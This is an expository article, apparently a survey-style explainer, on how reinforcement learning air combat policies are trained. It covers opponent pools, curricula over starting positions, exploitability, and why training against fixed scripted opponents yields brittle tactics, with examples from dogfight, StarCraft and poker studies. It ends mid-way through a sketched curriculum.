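# Curriculum and Opponent-Pool Training in Multi-Agent Air Combat

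## How is an air combat policy trained, and whom does it fight?

An air combat policy is a rule that maps what an aircraft observes, such as its own speed and the enemy's position, to its next action. Programmers traditionally wrote these rules by hand after interviewing pilots. Most researchers now use reinforcement learning, in which a computer learns the rules by trial and error in a simulator, with a numerical reward for doing well. In *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) sorted the field into 24 groups of studies and found that air-to-air combat, especially dogfighting, was the most frequent task. The intended uses of these policies include flying more realistic computer-controlled enemies in pilot training, finding new tactics, and flying pilotless combat aircraft.

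Besides choosing a learning algorithm, anyone training an air combat policy has to decide where each practice fight starts and who the enemy is. A curriculum is a planned or automatic ordering of the training tasks, usually from easy to hard. An opponent pool is a stored set of policies from which the training enemies come. Researchers use both because a policy learns only from the fights it has had.

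### One dogfight, step by step

Lockheed Martin's entry in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated dogfighting contest that ended in 2020, is a convenient example because *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly all of the entry's settings.

An episode is one fight between two simulated F-16s. Fifty times per simulated second, the policy, a neural network, receives an observation of both aircraft's position, velocity, attitude and health, plus its own aircraft's fuel, all without sensor noise. It returns an action, here four numbers that set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle, and the simulator moves both aircraft forward by a fiftieth of a second. An episode lasts at most 300 seconds, or 15,000 decisions.

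Each aircraft has a weapon engagement zone, a region ahead of its nose where the simulator counts an enemy as under fire without simulating any shots. In the Trials, this zone was a cone with an aperture of 2°, extending from 500 to 3,000 feet. An enemy inside it at a distance of d feet loses health at a rate of (3000 − d)/2500 per second, so the rate falls from 1 at the near edge to 0 at the far edge. An aircraft wins when its opponent's health reaches zero, either through damage or because the opponent drops below an altitude of 1,000 feet. If time runs out, the fight is a draw.

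The simulator's only reward is for damage, and it is sparse. An untrained policy may never get an enemy into a 2° cone, which leaves it with nothing to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore added shaped rewards, which are smaller, more frequent rewards for things that pilots consider good: pointing the nose at the enemy, closing in from behind and staying clear of the floor. Discounting makes these rewards even more important. The team multiplied future rewards by a discount factor of 0.99 for each step of delay, so at 50 steps a second, a hit ten seconds ahead counts for less than 1 per cent as much as a hit now.

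The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, then updates the policy, which is called the actor. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from an action in a given situation, and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Proximal policy optimization, also common in this field, learns only from the latest fights and limits how far one update can change the policy. With either algorithm, the cycle of fighting and updating continues for a very long time. The Lockheed agent had three such policies, plus a fourth that chose among them ten times a second, and each of the three took up to a month to reach its best performance.

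The policy learns tactics only through the reward, so what it learns depends on the opponents, starting conditions and gun model used in training. Gun models vary a good deal. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) gives each aircraft a firing zone 3.5 km long and 8° wide, with an 80 per cent chance of destroying a target for every hundredth of a second under fire. Pointing the nose at an enemy within range, even briefly, therefore nearly decides the fight. In the Trials, the zone was under a kilometre long and damage built up with time, so aircraft benefited from holding their aim. Win rates from the two simulations are therefore hardly comparable.

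### Simulators, and the two ranges of combat

Both teams built on JSBSim, an open-source program that computes how an aircraft moves from its aerodynamics and control inputs. Policies have to be trained in simulation because a single run can involve tens of thousands of fights and a novice policy crashes often. No simulator has become standard. Gorton and colleagues found none used by more than three of their 24 groups, and many groups had written their own.

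Combat within visual range is close-range dogfighting. Beyond visual range, pilots cannot see each other and fight with radar and guided missiles; the border lies at roughly 12 km on a clear day, depending on the size of the aircraft. The longer range changes what the policy has to decide. In the two-against-two setting of Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, each aircraft carries four missiles into an area of 200 by 100 km, and the policy picks one of ten commands: turn by 30° or 60°, climb, dive, launch a missile, and so on. A separate flight controller works the control surfaces. (Fights between teams raise problems of their own, such as which aircraft earned the reward.)

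Open simulators for this kind of combat are recent. *BVR Gym* (2024) built missile combat on top of JSBSim, with a policy that steers while the program fires automatically. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) also lets the policy decide when to fire and allows different aircraft types in one fight. Its faster version simulates about 104 seconds of a duel per real second, so a 15-minute engagement takes about nine seconds. Sun and Tan acknowledge that the radar and missiles are simplified, electronic warfare is incomplete, and weather and terrain are not fully treated. When a policy trained in such a program proves robust, it has been shown to handle other opponents inside the program, but not to work in real aircraft.

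### A frozen opponent is part of the environment

The standard model of a two-sided fight is a Markov game. In each state, both sides choose an action. The state and the two actions determine the probability of each possible next state, and each side receives a reward. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) formally defines the zero-sum version, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A dogfight scored by wins and losses fits this definition. The contest is still zero-sum when training uses shaped rewards, but the rewards usually are not, because a penalty for flying low reduces one pilot's reward without increasing the other's.

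Now suppose that the opponent's policy, written μ, is frozen: it still reacts to what happens in the fight, but it no longer learns. In state s the learner takes action a, and the opponent takes action b with probability μ(b | s). Averaging over b gives

$$P_\mu(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

where P is the original rule for the next state s′. The opponent's action has dropped out of the left-hand side. The same averaging removes it from the reward. What remains is an ordinary single-agent problem, known as a Markov decision process, with the opponent buried in the environment's rules. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used this reduction to train attackers against fixed victims, and *SUB-PLAY* (2024) contains a proof that a version of it survives when each side sees only part of the state.

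Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train a policy against a frozen opponent, but the learner can't distinguish the opponent's habits from fixed rules of the environment. If the opponent always breaks left when a pursuer comes within a kilometre, the learner treats that break as a regularity like gravity, because nothing in the training problem indicates that another enemy might act differently.

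The reduction requires the opponent's policy to stay fixed. If the opponent is also learning, the dynamics the learner faces change during training. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) treats the harder case of an adversary that may choose its policy based on everything the learner has played so far.

Training rarely uses a single start and a single enemy, so the full objective needs two distributions. Write ρ for the starting-state distribution, from which each episode's initial positions, headings, speeds and altitudes come, and σ for the opponent distribution, the probabilities with which the trainer picks each opponent. The training then looks for the policy π that maximises

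$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho,\; \mu \sim \sigma}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; \pi, \mu, s_0\Big].$$

J(π) is the average return of policy π, where the return is the sum of the rewards r at each step t, discounted by γ. The average is over starting states s₀ drawn from ρ, opponents μ drawn from σ, and any randomness in the fight.

Much of the trouble with air combat policies comes from two consequences of the formula. First, a state that is never reached adds nothing to J, so two policies that differ only in such states score the same, even if one of them would act badly there. Which states are reached depends on ρ and on how both sides fly, as *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) makes explicit. Second, J is an average. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a policy that always beats 99 per cent of its training opponents and always loses to the other 1 per cent scores 0.98.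 Learning to beat the rest would raise the score by only 0.02, so optimising J puts little weight on those losses.

When training draws opponents from σ, the policy is not told which opponent it faces and can infer this only from how the opponent flies. Gorton and colleagues note that most learned agents act on the current state alone, with no memory of earlier moments. Such a policy can hardly adapt to its current opponent, so it has to settle for one compromise that performs tolerably against the whole mixture.

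What happens to π as ρ and σ change is the question on which the whole subject turns.

### The kinds of opponent

The choices for σ run roughly from the least demanding to the most.

- A static opponent does not react at all. The usual one flies straight and level, as in a test used by *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022).
- A random opponent moves without purpose. Pope and colleagues had one, called Randy, that took a random action at every step.
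- A scripted opponent follows hand-written rules and does not learn. Scripts range from crude to very good: Li and colleagues started their pool with an expert agent built on rules by their own laboratory.
- The current self. This is self-play, in which the policy meets its own latest version. Where the two sides have different jobs, as with a drone that carries a net and the target it chases, each side can freeze in turn while the other adapts, a scheme described in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).
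- Earlier selves. In fictitious self-play the policy trains against a mixture of its predecessors, so as to answer their average behaviour. *AgilePE* (2026), on drones that chase and evade each other, picks uniformly among the stored versions and leaves out the current one.
- A pool, which can hold any of the above. The Lockheed agent trained against thirty different opponents in addition to itself, among them scripts, its own earlier versions and imitations of rival teams' agents. If the members keep training, and some have the task of finding the others' weaknesses, the pool is a league.

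*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed that several of these methods differ only in σ, the weights given to the policies trained so far. If the policies are ordered from the oldest to the one now learning, putting all the weight on the last gives plain training against the other side's current policy, and spreading it evenly over the earlier ones gives fictitious play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly separates an inner loop, which trains one policy, from an outer loop, which determines which policies are in the pool and how often each one plays. In plain self-play the pool has only one member, so the outer loop is not needed.

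Training can also use several kinds of opponent in turn. Selmonaj and colleagues first trained the learner against an aircraft that flew to random locations, then against one that pursued it, then through self-play, and finally against a mixture of the policies that self-play had produced.

### Best responses, cycles and exploitability

Judging these choices requires a few terms from game theory. Rock-paper-scissors illustrates all of them, with a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

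A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. The best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper. Training against a frozen opponent searches for a best response to that opponent, and training on σ searches for a best response to the mixture.

A mixed strategy chooses among policies at random with set probabilities, for instance rock half the time and paper the other half. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. At the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the score each side expects at equilibrium. It is 0 in rock-paper-scissors and in any dogfight where the two sides have equal aircraft and equal starts.

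A game is non-transitive when strategy A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Strategies in such a game can't be ranked from worst to best, so a new policy that beats its predecessor may be no better overall, and a rising win rate against the last version is poor evidence of progress. Only experiments can show how far this applies to air combat. Pope and colleagues found that none of their three low-level policies dominated the others. The aggressive policy did better from head-on offensive starts, while the one that sought position did better from neutral starts.

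Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent gains against a policy beyond the value of the game:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_\mu V(\mu, \pi) - v,$$

with V(μ, π) as the opponent's expected score and v as what the opponent would get at equilibrium. Someone who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each has an exploitability of one quarter, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Nobody can compute the maximum for a flight simulator. Researchers can only train a challenger and see how well it does, which gives a lower bound. A challenger that fails may simply have been a weak one.

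A policy can have the highest possible J and the worst possible exploitability at the same time. For example, a player trained against an opponent who always plays rock learns to play paper every time. The training worked correctly, since this is the optimal policy against that opponent, and J reaches 1. The player's exploitability is also 1, because anyone who plays scissors beats it in every round.

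A policy is brittle if it wins often against its training opponents but much less often against others, or from starts that ρ did not contain. One of the Lockheed policies averaged 28 wins in 100 against aggressive enemies and 22 against defensive ones, a difference too small to count as brittleness. A high win rate in training does not show whether a policy is brittle. Li and colleagues trained one version of their system only against opponents of fixed difficulty, saw it win often, and attributed this to overfitting to a single strategy. That is plausible, but their curve for it covers only training fights, and the versions they compared it with faced steadily harder enemies. Detecting a drop in win rate requires testing the policy against a held-out opponent, one it never met in training.

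## Why does training against one fixed or random opponent produce brittle tactics?

The best response to one opponent can work badly against others because the learner exploits that opponent's quirks, encounters only the situations that opponent creates, and isn't penalized for weaknesses that opponent doesn't attack. Training longer doesn't fix this, since it mostly brings the policy closer to the same best response.

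### Quirks, unseen situations and free weaknesses

A best response exploits every regularity in its opponent's behaviour that helps it win. Against an opponent that always breaks left, a policy that starts its own left turn half a second early wins more fights than one that waits to see which way the enemy goes. Training reinforces the early turn because a win by anticipation earns the same reward as a win by sound flying. Against a pilot who breaks right, the early turn gives up a good position.

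The opponent also limits which situations come up in training. If a scripted opponent never dives, the learner never practises following a diving enemy. The network will still output an action when an enemy dives, but no training fight has tested that action. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some of the drones trained to chase or evade each other responded badly or crashed when their opponent hovered or flew erratically.

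Training against a stronger opponent doesn't necessarily prevent brittle tactics. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) used a mathematical attacker-defender game whose perfect defence is known. Defenders trained against an optimal attacker did well against it, but clearly worse against an attacker that was in theory easier to beat but made different moves.

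Then there are weaknesses that cost nothing during training. Imagine two policies that both beat a script every time, one of which also guards against an attack from below. If the script never attacks from below, the two win equally often. The careful policy may even score lower, because guarding takes time and discounting makes a later win worth less. At the Lockheed team's discount rate, one extra second of caution cuts the present value of the coming win by about 40 per cent. Training can therefore actively remove a defence that this opponent never tests. (Gleave and colleagues trained attackers specifically to find such gaps.)

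### A game with three tactics

A game of rock-paper-scissors with some luck added is enough to quantify the harm. Tactic A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.9. Two pilots using the same tactic each win half the time. The table gives the probability that the row tactic beats the column tactic.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
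| **C** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the training opponent always plays A, the learner finds that its three tactics win 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 of the time, and it settles on C. Its training curve looks excellent, but an opponent that plays B beats it with probability 0.9. The value of this game is 0.5, so the learner's exploitability is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, the highest possible in this game. Training could not reveal this weakness because the opponent never played B.

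A player who picks each tactic a third of the time wins (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.5 against every opponent, so its exploitability is zero. Against the opponent that always plays A, C would win 0.9, so this player gives up 0.4. In this game, the specialist risks the same amount against a clever opponent.

Training against an opponent that mixes its tactics can still teach the learner to use only one. If the opponent plays A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, then C wins with probability 0.5 + 0.4(a − b). Against a nearly balanced opponent, with a = 0.34 and b = c = 0.33, C wins 0.504 of the time, A 0.500 and B 0.496. The best response is still to play C in every fight, and its exploitability is still 0.4. If the opponent is exactly balanced, all three tactics win half the time, so the learner gets no more reward for mixing them than for playing any one of them.

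Real training is noisier than this. A learner would need many thousands of fights to detect a difference of 0.004, and an algorithm with a bonus for varied choices, such as soft actor-critic, would keep mixing tactics when the differences are that small. A flying policy can also observe its opponent and switch tactics during the fight, which a player in this game can't do.

### The random opponent

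A random opponent has no habits to exploit and will eventually do everything, but this takes too long to be practical for training.

Suppose an aircraft has ten commands to choose from, as in the missile combat of Li and colleagues, and the only good counter to the learner's usual attack is one particular sequence of five commands. An opponent that picks commands uniformly at random produces this sequence with probability (1/10)⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the learner attacks once per fight and trains for 50,000 fights, there is a 61 per cent chance that it never meets the counter, which a competent enemy would use every time.

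Even a perfect learning algorithm would do little better, because it maximises average reward. With wins worth 1 and losses −1, the weakness lowers the average by at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ per fight against the random opponent. If fixing it would lower the average by more than that by slowing wins elsewhere, the optimal policy leaves it unfixed. The learner therefore gets almost no practice in defence, and defending better would barely increase its reward.

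A random opponent can teach short reactions, because a counter of two commands turns up once in a hundred tries, which is often enough to learn from. It can't teach an agent how to face a plan, because longer counters turn up too rarely.

The type of randomness also matters. Random stick movements many times a second largely cancel out, so the aircraft wobbles along without threatening anyone. The random opponent used by Selmonaj and colleagues instead flew to randomly chosen locations, which gave the learner a moving target to follow. Neither kind of opponent fights back on purpose, so the best response is to fly straight at it. A policy that has learned this will do the same against a dangerous opponent.

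### Dive and Chase

Han, Cheng and Lv (2024), in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight*, ran an air combat experiment that nearly isolates a single quirk. (A UCAV is an unmanned combat aerial vehicle, and DRL is deep reinforcement learning.) Two simulated F-16s fight with guns that can hit only targets 100 to 1,000 metres away and within 1° of the nose. One second under fire destroys an aircraft.

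Once a second, the learner picks one of eight manoeuvres, and a conventional autopilot flies it. Two chase the enemy by pointing either the flight path or the nose at it. The others are straight flight, a climb, a somersault, a split-S (roll upside down, then pull through towards the ground), a high yo-yo, in which the aircraft aims above the enemy to trade speed for height, and a low yo-yo, in which it aims below the enemy to trade height for speed.

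The training opponent was one decision tree, a fixed set of if-then rules that picks from the same manoeuvres. It checks the rules in this order:

- Protection. Below 1,000 metres, climb. Below Mach 0.3, fly straight to regain speed.
- Escape. If an enemy within 3 km is getting behind, do a somersault or a split-S.
- Yo-yo. If the enemy is ahead, more than 3 km away and at a suitable angle, do a high or low yo-yo, depending on which aircraft is faster.
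- Otherwise, chase the enemy.

Han and colleagues started the aircraft at random positions in an area 6 km square, at heights between 3 and 8 km and speeds between Mach 0.3 and 0.9, facing in any direction. In all ten training runs, the learner overtook the decision tree after about 50,000 of the 500,000 steps, and its highest win rate in tests of 100 fights ranged from about 80 to 90 per cent across runs. The team then tested the best learner from 400 random starts against the full tree and against versions with some rules switched off. The results with the yo-yo rule left on were as follows.

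| Opponent | Agent won (%) | Agent lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 85.75 | 9.25 |
| Without escape | 70.00 | 15.25 |
| Without protection | 55.75 | 31.25 |
| Without either | 53.00 | 31.50 |

Switching off the yo-yo rule as well changed the win rate by at most one percentage point, because the aircraft were rarely far enough apart for the rule to apply. Against the four trees without protection, the agent won between 53.0 and 56.5 per cent of its fights, about 30 points fewer than against the full tree. Losses more than tripled, and ties rose from 5 per cent to between 13 and 15.5 per cent. With 400 fights per opponent, the sampling error on each win rate is about 2 points, so chance does not explain the 30-point gap.

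Han and colleagues trace the gap to a tactic they call "Dive and Chase". In one fight they describe, both aircraft start at 5,000 metres and Mach 0.8, 4 km apart and facing opposite ways. For the first 110 seconds the agent performs low yo-yos and split-S manoeuvres, and the opponent follows it down. Near the ground the agent turns hard. The opponent drops below 1,000 metres, and its protection rule makes it stop fighting and climb. It returns to attack the agent, drops below 1,000 metres again after about 130 seconds, and climbs again. This time the agent pulls in behind it. The opponent's escape rule then triggers a somersault, but the agent somersaults at the same moment and stays behind it. The agent wins after 169 seconds.

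This is clever flying, and Han and colleagues present it as a new tactic that exploits a weakness in the opponent. It works because the opponent breaks off at a known height and then climbs in a known way. An enemy that kept fighting at 900 metres would not give the agent this opening.

The random starts did not prevent this. Every fight began at least 2 km above the height at which the rule applies, so the agent learned to bring the fight down itself. More importantly, the same rule was in force in every fight, regardless of the start. When σ contains a single opponent, varying ρ teaches the learner to reach the same quirk from many different starts.

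### What else could explain the drop?

The protection switch removes both the rule that makes an aircraft climb below 1,000 metres and the rule that makes it fly straight below Mach 0.3. Flying straight at low speed also makes an aircraft an easy target, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop is due to each rule.

Removing the protection rules may also have made the opponent stronger. If the rules were a handicap in a gunfight, any policy would win less often against an opponent without them, including a policy that had never learned to exploit them. This probably explains some of the lost wins, but Han and colleagues don't report how a reference pilot, such as the full tree, performs against the same reduced trees. On the other hand, an opponent without the height rule should hit the ground more often, which would give the agent easy wins, yet the agent's win rate still fell.

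The agent may also have lost because it faced situations it had never practised. Removing the escape rule alone cut its win rate to 70 per cent, although an opponent that doesn't try to escape should, if anything, be easier to shoot down. Either unfamiliarity or the loss of a habit the agent could exploit could explain this drop, but the pattern across the table suggests that exploitation was at least partly responsible. The escape rule changed the win rate by about 16 points when the opponent also had protection and by under 3 points when it didn't, as one would expect if the agent won by exploiting one rule and then the other. A count of the wins that involved a dive below 1,000 metres would be stronger evidence, but Han and colleagues report only one staged example.

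Selecting the best of ten learners matters less. It may have raised the 85.75 per cent figure by a few points, but hardly by 30, because the ten performed similarly. It also means that the evidence for "Dive and Chase" comes from one trained network, and the other nine may have won in other ways.

The agent could also win without its trick. It won more fights than it lost against all eight trees. In a second staged fight, which started at Mach 0.9, it used low yo-yos to turn faster than the opponent and won after 145 seconds without taking a hit or relying on the height rule. Its policy seems to have combined sound flying with exploitation, and a win rate against the training opponent can't show how much each contributed.

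### The missing comparison, from StarCraft

*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) supplies the control that the dogfight study lacks. It uses the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the computer game StarCraft II in which a team of learners fights a scripted enemy. The default script orders the enemy units to advance on the learners' starting point and attack what they see on the way. If they find nobody there, some of them get stuck. On one map, many learners had learned to hide at first and then kill the stuck units one at a time. This closely resembles "Dive and Chase", where the learner also steers the script into a state where it stops fighting properly.

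Deng and colleagues trained teams against the default script for 10 million steps with four standard algorithms, then tested them against new scripts. On 12 of 23 maps, none of the four won a single test fight. They also trained teams directly on the new scripts, which shows whether those scripts were simply too strong. On a map called MMM, the algorithm QMIX won 99 per cent of its fights after training on the new scripts and none after training on the default one. So the new enemy was beatable, and the failure came from the training. (On one of the 12 maps no algorithm won either way, so that result says nothing about brittleness.)

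Some tactics learned against a fixed opponent do transfer to others. On maps where a few ranged units face several melee fighters, the default script is hard to beat without kiting, which means alternately retreating and shooting so that the slower enemy never catches up. Some teams that learned to kite kept winning against the new scripts, in one case 86 per cent of the time, because kiting works against almost any slower enemy that has to come close. Training against a fixed opponent can therefore produce a general skill if narrower tactics won't beat that opponent, but a trainer can't easily tell in advance whether they will.

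Training against a few more opponents may not be enough to prevent brittle tactics. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a faster reimplementation of these battles and again saw near-perfect win rates collapse when the enemy's strategy changed. They then trained on several configurations, each combining an enemy strategy with a starting distance. With three training configurations, teams using a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimization won 75.7 per cent of fights on those three and 66.5 per cent on unseen ones. With ten, they won 53.7 per cent on the training configurations and 19.7 per cent on five unseen ones. With thirty, the figures were 53.5 and 17.2 per cent. Variety in the training set therefore doesn't guarantee robustness outside it. These results can't establish whether more variety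 hurts, because the test configurations differed and the training budget stayed at 10 million steps, so each configuration got a smaller share as their number grew.

### Poker, and partners from another run

Poker is a cleaner test because researchers can play millions of hands and compute near-equilibrium strategies for simplified versions of the game. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, built an approximate best response to each of seven poker programs and played every response against every program. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

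Each response beat the program it was built for, by margins from 33 to 2,170 per hand, but most lost to the other programs. The program A60 was so weak that its own best response won 2,170 per hand against it, nearly three times what a player loses by always folding. Yet all six responses built for other programs lost to A60. They were so specialised that they could not beat even a very weak opponent when its weaknesses differed from the ones they were built to exploit.

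These opponents were all frozen, but Lanctot and colleagues measured a related effect in agents that learn together. They repeated the same two-player training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired agents from different runs. If D is the average total reward of pairs that trained together and O is the average for pairs from separate runs, the proportional loss (D − O)/D measures what they call joint-policy correlation, which is how much each policy depends on the partner or opponent it trained with.

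In a laser tag game on a small grid, where an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam, the average score fell from 30.44 to 20.03 (34.2 per cent) on the smallest map. On the largest map, where the agents saw less of their surroundings, it fell from 20.15 to 5.71 (71.7 per cent). The agents had trained under identical rules with the same algorithm, but they had adapted to each other rather than to the game. In two other games, where agents collected apples or walked to their destinations and had little need to respond to each other, the average fell by only 0.3 and 2.2 per cent.

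The laser tag result should be applied to air combat with care. The score adds both players' rewards, and a tagged player loses no points, so a lower total means that players that hadn't trained together tagged each other less often. The total doesn't show who would win. A dogfight scored by wins and losses is zero-sum, so the measure would have to compare one side's win rate. The experiment does show that a policy can become dependent on one opponent even when that opponent is also learning.

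### When is one opponent enough?

Fixed opponents remain common partly because training against them takes little compute. Each of Han and colleagues' training runs took about 11 hours on one desktop computer, while each Lockheed policy took up to a month, though the Lockheed policies had the harder task of moving the control surfaces directly. Training against a fixed opponent is also stable, because the learner's problem does not change along the way.

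A script is also repeatable, so two teams can compare algorithms against the same enemy, and Sun and Tan still supply scripted opponents with their 2026 simulator. Repeatability helps only if people know what the script does. The StarCraft battles supposedly used the game's built-in AI at a "very difficult" setting. *SMAClite* (2023) reports that changing the difficulty left the rewards of randomly acting agents identical to at least ten decimal places, and concludes that the built-in AI almost certainly gives no orders in these battles. The enemy follows one order written into the map file, so for years researchers were comparing algorithms partly by how well they exploited that order.

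Varying the opponent can also make training harder. In one of Deng and colleagues' experiments, the enemy shot at either the nearest unit or the weakest one. A damaged unit should hang back from an enemy that targets the nearest unit, but step forward to draw fire from one that targets the weakest. Against either enemy alone, two standard algorithms won all or nearly all of their fights within 2 million steps. When the enemy chose between the two tactics at random for each fight, they won 37 and 39 per cent.

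If the real opponent is known, it is right to train a best response to it. The near-equilibrium program in the poker experiment did not lose to any of the seven others, but it won only 93 per hand against A60, while the specialist won 2,170. An interceptor built to catch one type of drone with one known autopilot could reasonably train against that autopilot alone.

However, the opponent must be known precisely. Two of the poker programs came from the same solver and the same simplified game, and differed only in how long the solver had run. The response built for one still beat the other, but by 75 per hand, compared with 106 for a response built for that second program. An air force's best guess at an enemy's tactics will usually differ from the real tactics by more than these two programs differed from each other.

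Johanson and colleagues propose a compromise, the restricted Nash response, which assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays the strategy most damaging to the player. At p = 1 this gives the best response to the model, and at p = 0 it gives an equilibrium strategy. In their experiments, strategies that gave up a little of their winnings against the modelled program were much less exploitable.

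The three-tactic game shows how favourable this trade-off can be. If the modelled opponent always plays A, then for any p between one third and two thirds, the restricted response plays C two-thirds of the time and A the rest. It beats that opponent with probability 0.77, compared with 0.9 for always playing C, but its exploitability is 0.13 instead of 0.4. It therefore keeps two-thirds of the specialist's advantage with a third of the exploitability. Computing such a response requires an equilibrium solver, which Johanson and colleagues could apply to a simplified poker game with about 6.45 billion states. That method cannot handle a flight simulator with continuous positions and speeds, so air combat researchers have to seek robustness by changing the fights the agent trains on.

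## What does varying the starting positions add, and in what order should difficulty rise?

Varying the starting positions trains a policy on situations it would otherwise rarely or never encounter. But a new policy can learn very little from the full range of starting positions, so many researchers begin with easy ones and gradually widen the range.

### What the starting-state distribution sets

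*Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025) trains its missile-escape policy on episodes whose starting states are drawn from a distribution ρ. Each episode starts the aircraft at a random altitude between 3,000 and 9,000 metres, a random speed between 280 and 470 metres per second, and a random heading. The missile starts 5 to 12 km away, in any horizontal direction and up to 15° above or below the aircraft. Roll and pitch always start at zero, so no episode begins in a steep bank or a dive.

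Speed matters as much as height here, because a pilot can trade one for the other. Ignoring drag, an aircraft at speed v can climb by v²/2g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is about 11,300 metres at the top speed and 4,000 at the lowest. The spread in speed is therefore equivalent to about 7,300 metres of height, more than the 6,000-metre spread in altitude.

In a dogfight, the angles between the aircraft largely decide who has the advantage. An offensive start puts the agent behind the enemy and pointing towards it, a defensive start reverses the roles, and a neutral start favours neither side. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* describes three neutral starts that make different demands. Aircraft that start face to face close quickly and must react to immediate danger, while aircraft that start back to back have time to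 plan. Aircraft that start side by side with opposite headings must gain an advantage gradually.

### One start is too few, and all of them may be too many

If every fight starts from the same positions against the same frozen script, and neither the pilots nor the simulator add randomness, every fight is identical. The learner can then win with a fixed sequence of stick movements, without reacting to the enemy. Training algorithms usually add some randomness to the learner's actions, but the fights still stay close to one path.

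A memorised opening is fragile. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors. At 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. The team removed the differences by truncating all states and actions to fewer decimal places, but starting the enemy 100 metres further away is a much larger change.

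At the opposite extreme, a very broad ρ fails because the learner is rarely rewarded. If an aircraft's nose points in a random direction, an enemy within range lies inside the 2° gun cone of the AlphaDogfight Trials about once in 13,000 tries. If a beginner wins one fight in 1,000 from random starts, 90 per cent of 100-fight batches contain no wins, and an update based on such a batch has no basis for favouring good actions over bad ones.

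In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained two simulated humanoids in a kick-and-defend game, where one tries to kick a ball through a goal that the other defends. When the ball always started in the same place, the agents overfitted to that position. With heavy randomisation of the ball and both agents, they never learned to kick. They did learn when the team started with a little randomisation and increased it during training, and the team reports that this worked in all of its games.

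The experiment offers suggestive but imprecise evidence. It tracks the kicker's win rate in only one game, and that rate also depends on how well the defender is learning. The schedule for widening ρ isn't stated. Because the training method included an early reward for approaching the ball, the result suggests that shaped rewards alone may not be enough for a beginner to learn with a very broad ρ.

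### The starts behind PHANG-MAN

Each policy in PHANG-MAN, Lockheed Martin's agent in the Trials, trained on a different mix of starting positions. Pope and colleagues sorted the starts from highly defensive to highly offensive, according to relative position, altitude and speed. The control-zone policy, which seeks a secure position behind the enemy, trained on the widest range. The two shooter policies trained only on starts where one aircraft already had the other in its gun zone, with each side having the advantage half the time. The selector, which switches between these policies, also trained on starts resembling those of the competition.

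| Policy | Random starts | Competition starts | Gun-zone starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control zone | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Both shooters | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Selector, most versions | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Selector, last two versions | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The gun-zone starts gave the shooters far more practice at firing and dodging than ordinary fights would have. Some of these fights ended after a single step, so the team gave both aircraft ten times the normal health to prolong them. All the mixes had a 25 per cent bias towards low altitude.

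The published results don't isolate the effect of varying the starting positions. The closest comparison is between versions 3 and 6 of the full agent, which combined the same two policies. Version 6 added random noise to the competition starts "to avoid overfitting", and wins minus losses over 300 test fights rose from 63 to 95. But version 3 also used an extra network to process past states, so the noise may not explain the gain. The test fights were also a poor test of unfamiliar starts, because they began from positions similar to those in the competition. Both the mix of starts and the reward changed between version 10 and the last two versions, so comparing those versions doesn't separate the two effects.

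### A curriculum made by hand

PHANG-MAN's mixes say which starts to include but not in what order. A hand-made curriculum for a gunfight could have three stages:

1. **Offensive.** The agent starts a kilometre behind a scripted enemy and roughly pointed at it. It only has to learn to aim, and the reward comes soon.
2. **Neutral.** The aircraft start side by side with opposite headings. The agent now has to get behind the enemy, but it already knows what to do from there. Its critic also gives such positions a high value, so the agent can tell that it is making progress long before it scores a hit.
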